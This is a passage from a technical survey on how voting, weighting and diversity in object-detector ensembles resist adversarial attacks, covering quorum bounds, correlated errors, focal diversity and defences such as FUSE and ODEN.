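Singh and colleagues found that the system would have avoided this error if it had given no answer unless at least two classifiers of different designs had reported. Requiring only a minimum number of scores would be weaker, because three of the five scores came from versions of one network that share a preprocessing step and failed together. An object detection ensemble could also flag a crashed member and leave it out of n. But if the operator lowers q at the same time without checking how many fooled members remain, an attacker could weaken the vote by crashing honest members.

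### How many fooled members a quorum survives

Suppose the attacker has fooled k of the n detectors, and the fusion rule keeps an object if at least q detectors report it. The limits of this quorum vote follow from counting votes.

To fabricate an object, the attacker makes all k fooled members report it in the same place. If no honest member makes the same mistake, the false object gets k votes, so blocking it requires

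q ≥ k + 1

To hide a real object, the attacker makes the k fooled members silent. If every honest member sees the object, it gets n − k votes, so keeping it requires

q ≤ n − k

Both conditions can hold only if k + 1 ≤ n − k, which means

n ≥ 2k + 1

An ensemble therefore needs at least three members, with q = 2, to withstand one fooled member, and at least five, with q = 3, to withstand two. An ensemble of six still withstands only two, but the operator can choose either q = 3 or q = 4. If half the members are fooled, every choice of q leaves the ensemble open to fabrication, hiding or both.

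An operator who is concerned about only one kind of attack can tolerate up to n − 1 fooled members by setting q to 1 against hiding or to n against fabrication. With either setting, an attacker needs to fool only one member for the other kind of attack to succeed.

Honest members also make mistakes. If up to m of them may miss an object, the hiding condition becomes q ≤ n − k − m. If up to f of them may make the same false report as the fooled members, the fabrication condition becomes q ≥ k + f + 1. The ensemble then needs

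n ≥ 2k + m + f + 1

With six members, two of them fooled, and q = 3, the vote can absorb one honest miss but no honest false report.

### How often a hidden object survives

Misses vary from object to object, so it helps to work with probabilities. Suppose each honest member finds an object with probability 0.8, independently of the others. An attacker hides it from two of six members, and the rule requires three reports. The object survives if at least three of the four honest members find it:

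4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.82

Without the attack, at least three of six members would find it with probability 0.98. The same calculation for every possible quorum gives:

| Votes required | Fooled members needed to invent an object | Object survives, no attack | Object survives, two members fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (affirmative) | 1 | >0.999 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.983 | 0.819 |
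| 4 | 4 | 0.901 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.655 | 0 |
| 6 (unanimous) | 6 | 0.262 | 0 |

Both q = 3 and q = 4 satisfy the counting bounds for two fooled members, but q = 4 loses most hidden objects because a single miss by an honest member removes the object. If the operator expects at most one fooled member, q = 2 is better than q = 3. For two fooled members, the operator can keep q = 3 and add two more honest detectors, which leaves six honest members during an attack and returns the survival probability to 0.98.

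The 0.8 figure is an average, and an attacker can wait for a scene that is harder than average. If each honest member finds a distant sign only half the time, the chance that at least three of four honest members report it drops to 0.31. The affirmative rule would still keep the sign with probability 0.94.

On ordinary images, requiring many detectors to agree can reduce accuracy when misses are common. In mixed-weather tests by Leiva and colleagues, requiring four of the six detectors to report an object gave an average F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.55 for the best single detector. However, they removed every detection that matched no real object before scoring, so the test measured the harm of rejecting real objects but not the benefit of rejecting invented ones.

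Keeping every report has its own cost on ordinary images, and *AdROD* uses disagreement between detectors to balance robustness against that loss of accuracy.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* bounds the reliability of any vote between the share of detections that all members get right and the share that at least one gets right. Fooling one member on every object reduces the lower limit to zero, but the upper limit may hardly change because it depends on what the remaining members still find. In the example with two fooled members, at least one of the others finds the hidden object with probability 0.998. The affirmative rule reaches this limit, but a quorum of three does not.

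### Why averaging confidence takes more members

Confidence averaging has a similar bound, but a stricter one. Suppose the fusion step keeps an object if its Weighted Boxes Fusion score reaches a threshold t, and each member contributes at most one box. Fooled members can report a false object with a confidence of 1.0, which gives it a score of k/n. Honest members are usually less certain about a real object. If all of them see it with an average confidence of c, and the fooled members stay silent, its score is c(n − k)/n. Blocking fabrication and hiding together therefore requires

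k/n < t ≤ c(n − k)/n

For n detectors, of which k are fooled, a suitable threshold exists only if n > k(1 + 1/c), where c is the average confidence of the honest detectors. If c is 1, this is the same bound as for counting. If c is 0.5, it becomes n > 3k, so tolerating two fooled detectors requires an ensemble of at least seven instead of five. The ensemble must be larger because the attacker can inflate the fooled detectors' confidence. A quorum vote gives every report above the detector's confidence threshold the same weight, so raising the confidence further gains the attacker nothing.

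Max scoring does not protect against fabricated objects. If one fooled detector reports a false object with a confidence of 1.0, that object gets the highest possible score, however many unfooled detectors report nothing.

### How a coordinated minority wins the label

Under a mislabelling attack, the members may agree that an object is present but disagree about what it is. In a plurality vote, k fooled members that output the same wrong label give it k votes, so the correct label wins outright only if at least k + 1 honest members output it. If all honest members detect the object and label it correctly, this again requires n ≥ 2k + 1.

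In practice, m honest members may miss the object and another s may give it some other wrong label. The requirement then rises to

n ≥ 2k + m + s + 1

This assumes that none of the s members happens to choose the attacker's label, which would take a vote from the correct label and add one to the wrong one. If two of six members are fooled into reporting a stop sign as an umbrella, the umbrella wins with two votes when two honest members miss the sign, one calls it a traffic light and only one gets it right. If the fooled members had reported an umbrella and a kite instead, all four labels would have tied with one vote each. An attacker who can coordinate the errors therefore needs fewer honest mistakes to win.

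Suppose an attacker makes two of six detectors agree on the same wrong label. Each honest detector finds the object with probability 0.8 and, when it does, labels it correctly 90 per cent of the time, with its labelling errors spread evenly over three wrong classes. Honest detectors err independently. The correct label then wins the vote outright for about 65 per cent of objects, ties for 24 per cent and loses for 11 per cent. Without the attack, it would win outright for about 99 per cent.

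The result for almost a quarter of the objects thus depends on the tie-breaker. Leiva and colleagues choose the label with the highest confidence, which preserved some of plurality's accuracy under attack in their tests. An attacker who controls a member's output can defeat this tie-breaker by setting the confidence to 1.0, which would reduce the correct label's share to 65 per cent. When three of six members are fooled, as in their attack, the correct label can at best tie, even if the other three are right.

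A voting rule could also require a minimum number of votes for a label and list the object as "unknown" if no label gets enough. In the example with two fooled members, if the rule requires three matching votes, the attacker's label can qualify only when an honest member makes the same mistake, which happens for about 10 per cent of objects. A car can still brake for an unknown object in its path, but labelling a stop sign "unknown" may be as harmful as mislabelling it, because the car has to identify the sign to respond correctly.

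Adding a general quorum does not solve the labelling problem. In the version that Leiva and colleagues tested, a report counts towards the quorum whatever its label. Fooled detectors that mislabel an object therefore help it reach the quorum and then vote for the wrong label.

### Errors that members share

The probabilities above assume that honest members err independently. Software engineers made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews its history. If failures are independent and rare, the chance that most versions fail together shrinks exponentially as the number of versions grows. But programmers with similar training misread the same instructions in the same way, and researchers found that a few kinds of fault caused most of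 the shared failures in one set of programs. Later work found that voting could still help without independence, though less than the simple calculation suggests.

Neural networks also tend to fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, measured this in whole-image classifiers trained on small academic datasets. The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 0.60 even when they differed in training data, design and starting weights. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the networks always fail together. Committees of up to five networks performed far worse than they would have with independent errors.

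The correlation may be different for object detectors, but the figure gives an idea of the effect. If two members each miss 20 per cent of objects independently, both miss 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.60, both miss

0.2² + 0.60 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.136

or 13.6 per cent. For larger groups, the result also depends on how the errors cluster. One simple model assumes that in 60 per cent of scenes, all honest members either find the object together or miss it together, and that in the rest they err independently. Each member still finds 80 per cent of objects, and every pair has a correlation of 0.60.

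| Six members unless noted | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes required, no attack | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Three votes required, two fooled | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Three votes required, two fooled, eight members | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| One vote required, two fooled | 0.998 | 0.88 |

The attacked ensemble of six hardly changes, because it had little redundancy left to lose. Adding members or accepting a single report now helps less. Two extra members raised the survival probability from 0.82 to 0.98 when errors were independent, but here they raise it only from 0.81 to 0.87.

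Correlation can also increase k, the number of fooled members. The bound n ≥ 2k + 1 holds however errors are correlated, but an attack that transfers between similar members may fool three of them in an ensemble designed to tolerate one.

### Weighting members by past reliability

Some detectors are better than others, so many fusion methods weight the members' votes rather than giving them one vote each. Members get more weight if they did well on validation images, which the developers set aside to measure and tune performance. Solovyev and colleagues tuned such weights for Weighted Boxes Fusion, and Pavlitska and colleagues found that scaling each member's confidences by its relative mAP improved every fusion method they compared.

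The gain from weighting can be small. In the weapon detection study, Jadhav and colleagues obtained an mAP of 0.838 with weights based on each detector's mAP, 0.833 with equal weights, and 0.828 with weights based on rank. They attribute the drop with rank-based weights to giving the weaker detectors too little influence. None of these tests included an attacker.

In a weighted vote, let W be the sum of all weights and F the sum of the fooled members' weights. A false object can get a weighted vote of F, and a real object that the fooled members hide can get at most W − F. A threshold can separate the two only if F < W − F, which means the fooled members must hold less than half of the total weight.

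Giving detectors unequal votes can reduce the number of fooled detectors that an ensemble survives. For seven detectors on COCO, Solovyev and colleagues settled on weights of 4, 5, 7, 9, 8, 5 and 5. They used these weights to average boxes and scores, but in a weighted vote the three heaviest detectors would hold 24 of the 43 votes, so fooling those three could defeat the ensemble. Seven equal votes can withstand any three fooled detectors. Four of the seven detectors were versions of one design, EfficientDet, and an attack that fooled all four would have a majority with either weighted or equal votes.

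Steeper weights can let one detector outvote all the others. One of the schemes that Jadhav and colleagues tried squares the ranks of the four detectors, giving weights of 1, 4, 9 and 16. In a weighted vote, the best detector would hold 16 of the 30 votes, more than the other three combined. Their mAP-based weights give the best detector only about 29 per cent of the total, so the ensemble can still withstand any one fooled member.

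Even weights that are optimal without an attacker can remove this protection. If members answer a yes-or-no question independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a member that is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A member that is right 95 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time gets 1.39. In an ensemble with one 95 per cent member and two 80 per cent members, the strongest member outweighs the other two combined, so the ensemble always gives that member's answer.

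| | Equal votes | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 94.4% | 95% |
| Correct when the strongest member is fooled | 64% | 0% |
| Correct when one weaker member is fooled | 76% | 95% |

Weighting the detectors' votes helps if the attacker fools a weak detector, but it fails if the attacker fools the most trusted one, which an attacker who knows the weights would target. Past accuracy on ordinary images is little reason to trust a detector here, because it does not measure how easily an attack can fool the detector.

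Some methods adjust trust to the score of each detection instead of giving each detector one fixed weight. *Dynamic Belief Fusion for Object Detection* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2015) looks up how precise a detector was on validation images at the score it has just given, and uses that precision as the support for "object". It splits the rest between "no object" and "undecided", then combines the support from all detectors with a formula called Dempster's rule.

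Lee and colleagues leave a detector out of the calculation if it has no box near the object. This suits detectors that often miss things, but it also means that detectors with no box can't lower the support for a false one, even when they are the majority. Suppose an attacker makes a trusted detector report a car that isn't there, with a score at which the detector was 95 per cent precise on validation images. If no other detector reports the car, its fused support stays at 0.95. The method then behaves like the affirmative rule, and the detector's high validation precision gives the false car more support.

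Pavlitska and colleagues instead trained a small network, called a gate, to set the weights for each image. They combined a detector trained on daytime images with one trained on night-time images, and the gated ensemble was usually more accurate than a fixed one. The gate computes the weights from the detectors' internal features, so a patch that disturbs those features could also change the weights. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could try to design a patch that both fools one detector and shifts weight towards it.

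An operator who wants to keep reliability weights can limit the damage by capping them. For the ensemble to withstand k fooled detectors, the k largest weights must add up to less than half of the total, with some margin for objects the other detectors miss.

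## Choosing detectors that do not fail together

Given the bound n ≥ 2k + 1, an operator can strengthen a vote by adding detectors or by making sure that one attack fools fewer of them. Adding detectors does little if the new ones share the old ones' weaknesses, because k then rises along with n.

*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, published in 2023, expresses this as a formula. It defines an ensemble's vulnerability as the largest change in the members' average loss that a pixel change of limited size can cause, averaged over images. Each member has a gradient, which gives the direction of pixel change that raises its loss fastest. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the vulnerability of N members is proportional to

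√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

A single detector has a value of 1 on this scale.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1 |

Three detectors with a correlation of 0.2 are less vulnerable than twenty with a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, vulnerability never falls below 0.71, however many detectors the operator adds.

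The derivation assumes that the pixel change is small enough that each loss changes in proportion to it, and that all the gradients follow the same zero-mean distribution. The paper justifies the zero mean by saying that the members have finished training. However, training brings the average gradient with respect to the network's weights close to zero, not necessarily the average gradient with respect to the pixels. Also, a fusion rule votes on finished detections instead of averaging losses, so halving the vulnerability does not halve the number of lost objects. The formula is therefore best read as showing only the direction of the effect.

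### Do attacks carry over from convolutional detectors to transformers?

Detectors built in different ways may share fewer weaknesses for an attack to exploit. Most older detectors are convolutional networks, which build up their description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Transformers use attention, which relates each part of the image to every other part. Many detectors combine the two, for example by placing transformer layers on top of a convolutional backbone, which extracts features from the image.

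In February 2026, Winter and colleagues published a benchmark of how well attacks transfer between seven detectors. All seven had learned from COCO, and the test images came from PASCAL VOC 2007. The benchmark used four digital attacks and no patches:

- OSFD suppresses the features a network relies on most and amplifies those around them, which causes errors of every kind.
- CAA and EBAD change labels.
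- PhantomSponges adds one fixed pattern to every image to fabricate objects.

The researchers generated the attacks using YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and, for OSFD only, a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone. CAA used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together. The other four detectors served only as targets. The table gives each detector's mAP without an attack and the percentage of that mAP it lost under attack.

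| Detector (backbone) | mAP, no attack | CAA, stronger setting | EBAD, made on YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | OSFD, made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (convolutional) | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 |
| FCOS (convolutional) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN (convolutional) | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR (convolutional, then transformer) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
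| Mask R-CNN (transformer) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 |
| YOLOX (convolutional) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| DINO (transformer throughout) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 |

PhantomSponges took less than 20 per cent from any detector and 2.3 per cent from DINO.

Winter and colleagues base their conclusion that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors mainly on DINO. DETR, which has transformer layers on a convolutional backbone, lost about as much accuracy to the OSFD attack as the convolutional detectors did. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, lost 85.5 per cent to an attack made on YOLOv3, and the convolutional YOLOX held up better than it did against the two mislabelling attacks. DINO also has a much larger backbone than Mask R-CNN and the best accuracy without an attack. With only one detector like DINO in the benchmark, we can't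 tell which of these differences protects it.

DINO's advantage may shrink once attackers target it. OSFD hurt DINO more when the attack was generated from the Swin-based Mask R-CNN than from a convolutional detector, and no attack in the benchmark was generated from DINO itself. Winter and colleagues tried AFOG, a 2025 attack designed for transformers. It cut DETR's mAP to 13.23 per cent at the image size the attack works with, but DETR scored 66.56 per cent after they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, so they left AFOG out of the benchmark.

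OSFD took an average of 44 seconds per image on a graphics card, so it suits an attacker who prepares images in advance better than one who must alter live video. Printed patches may transfer differently between detectors.

### What one resistant member adds to a vote

Adding DINO to a team of convolutional detectors helps less than its own score suggests. Winter and colleagues also report the share of real objects that each detector both finds and labels correctly. Under OSFD made on YOLOv3, that share falls from 85.8 to 25.6 per cent for YOLOv3, from 89.8 to 30.5 for Faster R-CNN, from 94.2 to 34.5 for YOLOX and from 96.9 to 84.9 for DINO. If members err independently, these shares give the results of a vote that requires two matching reports from three members:

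| Team | Correct objects, no attack | Correct objects, under OSFD |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, YOLOX | 97% | 22% |
| YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN, DINO | 98% | 42% |
| YOLOv3 and two members as resistant as DINO | 99% | 79% |
| DINO alone | 97% | 85% |

With only one resistant member, the vote discards most of DINO's correct detections because neither of the other detectors reports them. Accepting anything that at least one detector reports would recover 92 per cent of objects, but it would also accept every false object, and OSFD produces many of those. The vote benefits from resistant members only when they form a majority. Two transformers of similar design would probably share some weaknesses, so the 79 per cent in the third row is optimistic.

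An operator can also train detectors to resist attacks instead of looking for ones that already do. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on attacked images, three-quarters of them made with OSFD and a quarter with a strong setting of EBAD. Its mAP under OSFD was 68.9 per cent, against 8.3 for a copy fine-tuned on ordinary images. Without an attack, mAP dropped from 75.8 to 73.0 per cent. On strong EBAD images, a copy trained only on OSFD scored 53.5 per cent, against 64.8 for the one trained on the mixture, so resistance to one kind of attack did not fully carry over to the other. The test attacks were of the same kinds as those in the training images, so it is unclear how well the detector would resist a new kind.

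### Focal diversity

The names of the architectures are only a rough guide to whether detectors fail together. Focal diversity measures this from the failures themselves. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* adapts it from image classifiers to detectors by counting individual objects instead of whole images:

1. Run all members on validation images and record which of the marked objects each one misses or gets wrong.
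2. Pick one member, called the focal member, and keep only the objects it got wrong.
3. Measure how often the members fail together on those objects.
4. Repeat with each member as the focal member, and average the results.

For step 3, let pᵢ be the share of the kept objects on which exactly i of the N members fail. Then

p(1) = sum over i of (i / N) × pᵢ

p(2) = sum over i of (i / N) × ((i − 1) / (N − 1)) × pᵢ

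λ = 1 − p(2) / p(1)

p(1) is the probability that a randomly picked member fails on a randomly picked object from this set, and p(2) is the probability that two different members both fail on it. The score λ is 1 if the focal member is always alone in failing, and 0 if everyone fails whenever it does. With equal weights, the focal diversity of the team is the average of its members' λ.

Consider two teams of three detectors and a set of ten objects. Every detector gets three of the ten wrong.

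| Team | Member | Objects it gets wrong | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 |
| First | B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 |
| First | C | 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 |
| Second | D | 1, 2, 3 | 0.125 |
| Second | E | 1, 2, 3 | 0.125 |
| Second | F | 1, 2, 4 | 0.143 |

With A as the focal member, A fails alone on objects 1 and 2 and together with B on object 3, so p₁ = 2/3 and p₂ = 1/3. This gives p(1) = (1/3)(2/3) + (2/3)(1/3) = 4/9 and p(2) = (2/3)(1/2)(1/3) = 1/9, so λ = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Averaged over the focal members, λ is 0.83 for A, B and C, and 0.13 for D, E and F. If two correct reports are enough, A, B and C fail only on object 3, while D, E and F fail on objects 1, 2 and 3, which is no better than any of them alone.

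A pairwise version of the score replaces λ with the share of the kept objects on which two members disagree (one is right and the other wrong), averaged over all pairs. For focal member A, A and B disagree on two of the three objects, A and C on all three, and B and C on one, so the score is 0.67.

The published scores are also rescaled, so they cannot be compared directly with those in the example. Two versions of the EfficientDet detector have a published score of exactly 0, but they must sometimes disagree, because together they are more accurate than either alone. A score of 0 therefore seems to mean that a team is the least diverse of those compared.

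On COCO, the more diverse teams were more accurate. The pool had three versions of EfficientDet, two of DetectoRS and one YOLOv5. The best single detector had an mAP of 52.2 per cent, and all six together had 53.2 per cent.

| Team | Pairwise focal diversity | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two EfficientDets | 0 | 51.4 |
| One EfficientDet, one DetectoRS | 0.907 | 53.4 |
| Three EfficientDets | 0 | 51.5 |
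| Two EfficientDets, one DetectoRS | 0.574 | 53.6 |
| Three EfficientDets, YOLOv5 | 0 | 50.7 |
| Two EfficientDets, two DetectoRS | 0.774 | 53.7 |

Two well-chosen detectors did slightly better than the whole pool. Adding YOLOv5 to the three EfficientDets gave a team with a diversity of 0 and a lower mAP, even though YOLOv5 has a different design. These examples were selected as the most and least diverse teams of each size, and the differences are a few points at most.

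### Searching for a team

A pool of M detectors contains 2^M − M − 1 possible teams of two or more, which is 57 teams for six detectors and 2,036 for eleven. Testing every team under several attacks takes a lot of computing. A diversity score lets the operator discard most teams after running each detector once.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench*, studied the same problem for classifiers. They formed all 247 possible teams from eight simple classifiers on each of three small datasets. Between 6 and 9 per cent of the teams did at least as well as the best single classifier. On each dataset, the best team had fewer than eight members and was more accurate than all eight together. On one dataset, a team of four reached 92.75 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.00 per cent for all eight, even though one of the four reached only 86.25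 per cent on its own. Differences this small could come from picking the best of 247 results.

The team with the highest diversity score is not always a good one. In earlier work, Wu and colleagues found that the most diverse team according to Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two raters, was sometimes no better than a team picked at random. Researchers developed focal diversity while trying to improve on such measures.

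A more serious limitation for defence is that the score usually comes from ordinary validation images. Members that miss different objects in fog or darkness may still be fooled by the same adversarial pattern. However, the formula would also work on attacked images. An operator could attack one member, take the objects it then gets wrong, and count how often the others get them wrong too. This would measure transfer directly, but only for the attacks the operator tried.

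### FUSE

Chow and Liu (2021), in *Robust Object Detection Fusion against Deception*, built a complete defence called FUSE around diverse teams of detectors. FUSE selects detectors that fail differently, and it can also train detectors jointly to make them more diverse. Joint training can create differences that the available detectors lack, but it requires control over the training of every detector, so an operator who downloads finished detectors can only use selection.

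The fusion step has three tiers, which decide whether an object is present, where its box should be and what label it gets. All three depend on dividing a graph into groups. Chow and Liu's (2021) published code takes a list of boxes, each with a label, a confidence, coordinates and the name of the ensemble member that produced it. The operator sets the IoU threshold and the number of members, which the program cannot infer from the list because a member that outputs no boxes does not appear in it.

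*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, on which Chow and Liu also worked, spells out a version of the procedure:

1. Drop each detection whose objectness is below a threshold set for its member.
2. For each class, draw a graph in which every remaining box is a point. Connect two boxes if their IoU is at least 0.5, and give the connection a weight equal to the IoU.
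3. Divide the graph into cliques, groups in which every box connects to every other. Of all possible divisions, choose the one with the largest total weight inside the groups.
4. Accept a group if its boxes come from at least half of the members.
5. Give the accepted object the highest confidence in the group and a box that averages all the group's boxes, weighted by confidence.
6. Keep the group's other boxes in the list too, but multiply each one's confidence by 1 − IoU, where the IoU is its overlap with the averaged box.

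Unlike greedy grouping, choosing the division with the largest total weight gives the same result regardless of the order of the boxes. In the "train" example with a threshold of 0.6, it always pairs SSD512 with YOLOv3, whose boxes overlap most.

Step 4 decides whether an object is present by counting the distinct members that detected it, not the boxes. It also determines the label. If one of three members labels a stop sign as an umbrella, the umbrella group has only one vote and is rejected, while the stop sign group has two and is accepted. Like any rule that accepts an object with half the votes, this one can accept a false object when two of four members are fooled.

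Step 6 handles crowded scenes, where a second box in the group may belong to a second object of the same class. It also gives an attacker a small opening, because a fooled member can draw a box that overlaps the averaged box by just over half, and that box stays in the final list with nearly half its original confidence. Whether this matters depends on the confidence threshold the system applies afterwards.

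Chow and Liu tested FUSE with eleven detectors from three families on two benchmark datasets, using attacks that included adversarial patches. They report strong robustness against the leading attacks of the time and support this with a formal analysis. The formula at the start of this section comes from a later analysis by the same group. It shows how vulnerability falls as the detectors become less correlated, but it does not guarantee that any particular object will still be detected correctly under attack.

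### ODEN and the added segmentation network

The group developed the approach further in two works from 2023. One is Chow's dissertation, where the defence is called ODEN. ODEN uses optimisation algorithms and focal diversity to pick a team of detectors, then fuses their outputs in three stages. Chow presents it as a defence against attacks that transfer between models, and evaluates it against TOG and other attacks.

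The other 2023 work, *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, adds a semantic segmentation network to the ensemble. This network solves a different problem from the detectors, assigning a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. To combine its output with theirs, the fusion step finds connected regions of same-class pixels, discards the small ones and draws the tightest box around each of the rest. The box's confidence is the network's average score for that class within the region. Two people whose regions touch would get a single box.

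In one experiment, researchers added a segmentation network, DeepLabv3, to an ensemble of three detectors, SSD512, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. In one photograph of a bus, SSD512 and YOLOv3 missed the bus and Faster R-CNN reported a person who wasn't there, so the three detectors together missed the bus. With DeepLabv3 added, the ensemble found it with a confidence of 0.573. DeepLabv3's mAP by itself was 56.49 per cent, lower than that of any of the three detectors, but its errors differed from theirs.

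To test the ensemble under attack, the researchers used TOG to attack only SSD512 on 500 PASCAL VOC images, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 levels. The table gives the mAP in per cent. The simplest ensemble pools the boxes with NMS.

| Detectors and fusion | No attack | Hiding | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 alone | 73.11 | 31.23 | 1.20 |
| Three detectors, pooled with NMS | 80.95 | – | 44.15 |
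| Three detectors, clique fusion | 85.98 | 67.55 | 65.93 |
| Four detectors, clique fusion | 84.68 | 69.46 | 68.36 |
| Three detectors and segmentation, clique fusion | 86.22 | 70.79 | 71.75 |

Clique fusion gained 21.8 points over pooling under the mislabelling attack and 5 points without an attack. Adding segmentation gained another 5.8 points under mislabelling and 3.2 under hiding. Part of that gain came from having a fourth member, since adding CenterNet, an ordinary detector, instead of segmentation gained 2.4 points under mislabelling and 1.9 under hiding. One reason may be that the team needs reports from half its members, so a team of four still needs only two and has one more member to supply them. The remaining 3.4 points under mislabelling and 1.3 under hiding are a better estimate of what segmentation contributed. That difference grew to more than 4 points for both attacks when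 the attacker could change pixels by up to 32 levels.

The paper also expresses its results as multiples of the attacked detector's score, up to 101 times, but these ratios mostly reflect how close to zero that score had fallen. A more demanding comparison is with the two detectors that weren't attacked, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which together had an mAP of 85.32 per cent on the unattacked images. The three-member team scored about 66 under mislabelling, so the attack on SSD512 still lowered mAP by up to 19 points, both because SSD512 made wrong reports and because the attack partly transferred to the other two. In one of the paper's examples, it also made Faster R-CNN report a person and a bicycle that weren't there.

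The damage depended strongly on which detector the attacker targeted. The three-detector team scored about 76 per cent under either TOG attack when the target was YOLOv3, and 81 to 82 per cent when it was Faster R-CNN. Attacking SSD512 lowered the team's score most, even though SSD512 was the least accurate of the three without an attack.

The paper also offers evidence that diversity, and not only size, protects a team. The team of SSD512 and YOLOv3 had a pairwise focal diversity of 0.519, compared with 0.991 for the team of three, and its mAP fell from 84.22 to 40.00 per cent under mislabelling. But the pair also had a looser vote, because one detector is half of a team of two. The fusion step therefore accepts every report from either detector, including all of SSD512's wrong labels. The comparison cannot separate the effect of low diversity from that of the looser vote.

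### The attacks that came afterwards

FUSE, ODEN and the segmentation ensemble date from 2021 to 2023, and the newer attacks are a harder test than those available when their designers evaluated them. The segmentation study assumed that the attacker can access only one detector, and its attack, TOG, was published in 2020 and was not designed to transfer. Winter and colleagues excluded TOG from their benchmark because it transferred so poorly. When they attacked one implementation of YOLOv3 with TOG's hiding attack, its mAP fell from 78.72 to 17.22 per cent, while another implementation's mAP fell only from 75.84 to 66.87 per cent on the same attacked images. A test with TOG therefore mostly shows whether fusion copes with one fooled member out of three or four, which it should according to the counting bounds.

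No published test appears to have run OSFD, CAA or EBAD against any of these three defences. Winter and colleagues tested detectors one at a time, but one set of images, made with OSFD on YOLOv3 alone, reduced the mAP of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN by more than 90 per cent each. These are two of the three detectors in the segmentation study's team. The team's versions were trained on different images, so their losses may not be exactly the same. If the losses are similar, a single attack would fool two of the three detectors, and the team would lose its majority.

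## Accepting the largest set of detections that is nearly free of conflict

*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to counting votes, a fusion rule that accepts as many labelled objects as possible while keeping contradictions among the labels under a limit, the conflict budget δ. The paper first circulated in May 2025 and appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. In an August 2026 extension, Leiva and colleagues changed how the rule recognises errors and tested it against an attacker for the first time.

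The rule is a form of consistency-based abduction. Abduction means reasoning from observations back to an explanation, as when a mechanic suspects a flat tyre because a car pulls to one side. Engineers have long used it to diagnose machines, by looking for a set of faulty parts that would make the readings consistent with how the machine should work. In an ensemble, the observations are the members' detections, and the explanation is a list of which members to trust for which classes. With six members and four classes, the list has 24 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible explanations.

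Integer programming is one way to search through so many combinations. The designer represents each choice by a whole-number variable, here 0 or 1, writes the requirements as inequalities, and specifies a sum to maximize. A general-purpose solver then finds the best combination, usually without trying them all. These problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but Leiva and colleagues found that the structure of theirs is simple enough to solve them in practice.

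### Rules that flag a member's likely errors

Before the members' detections meet, each member's list goes through a filter that removes reports that are probably wrong. The filter consists of error-detection rules of this form:

error(member, class, object) if the member gives the object that class and a warning cue is present

The rules come from *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023), which used them to check networks that identify a means of transport from GPS tracks. The learning algorithm builds a rule for each class by adding cues one at a time from a list of candidates. At each step, it adds the cue that lets the rule catch the most real errors while keeping the number of correct outputs flagged by mistake within a limit. It stops when no remaining cue meets the limit. The limit is ε times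 the number of real examples of the class, so ε is the largest loss of recall the designer will accept on the training data.

Suppose the training images contain 160 vehicles, and a member reports 100, of which 80 are right. Its precision is 0.80 and its recall 0.50. With ε = 0.05, a rule may flag up to 0.05 × 160 = 8 correct reports. If it flags 20 reports, of which 15 are wrong and 5 are right, 80 reports remain and 75 of them are right. Precision rises to 0.94 and recall falls to 0.47. Xi and colleagues proved that the loss of recall is

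(1 − a) × s × recall / precision

where s is the share of the member's reports that the rule flags and a is the share of flags that are right. Here that gives 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.031, or 5 of the 160 vehicles. Precision improves only if a is higher than the member's ordinary error rate for the class, which is 20 per cent in this example.

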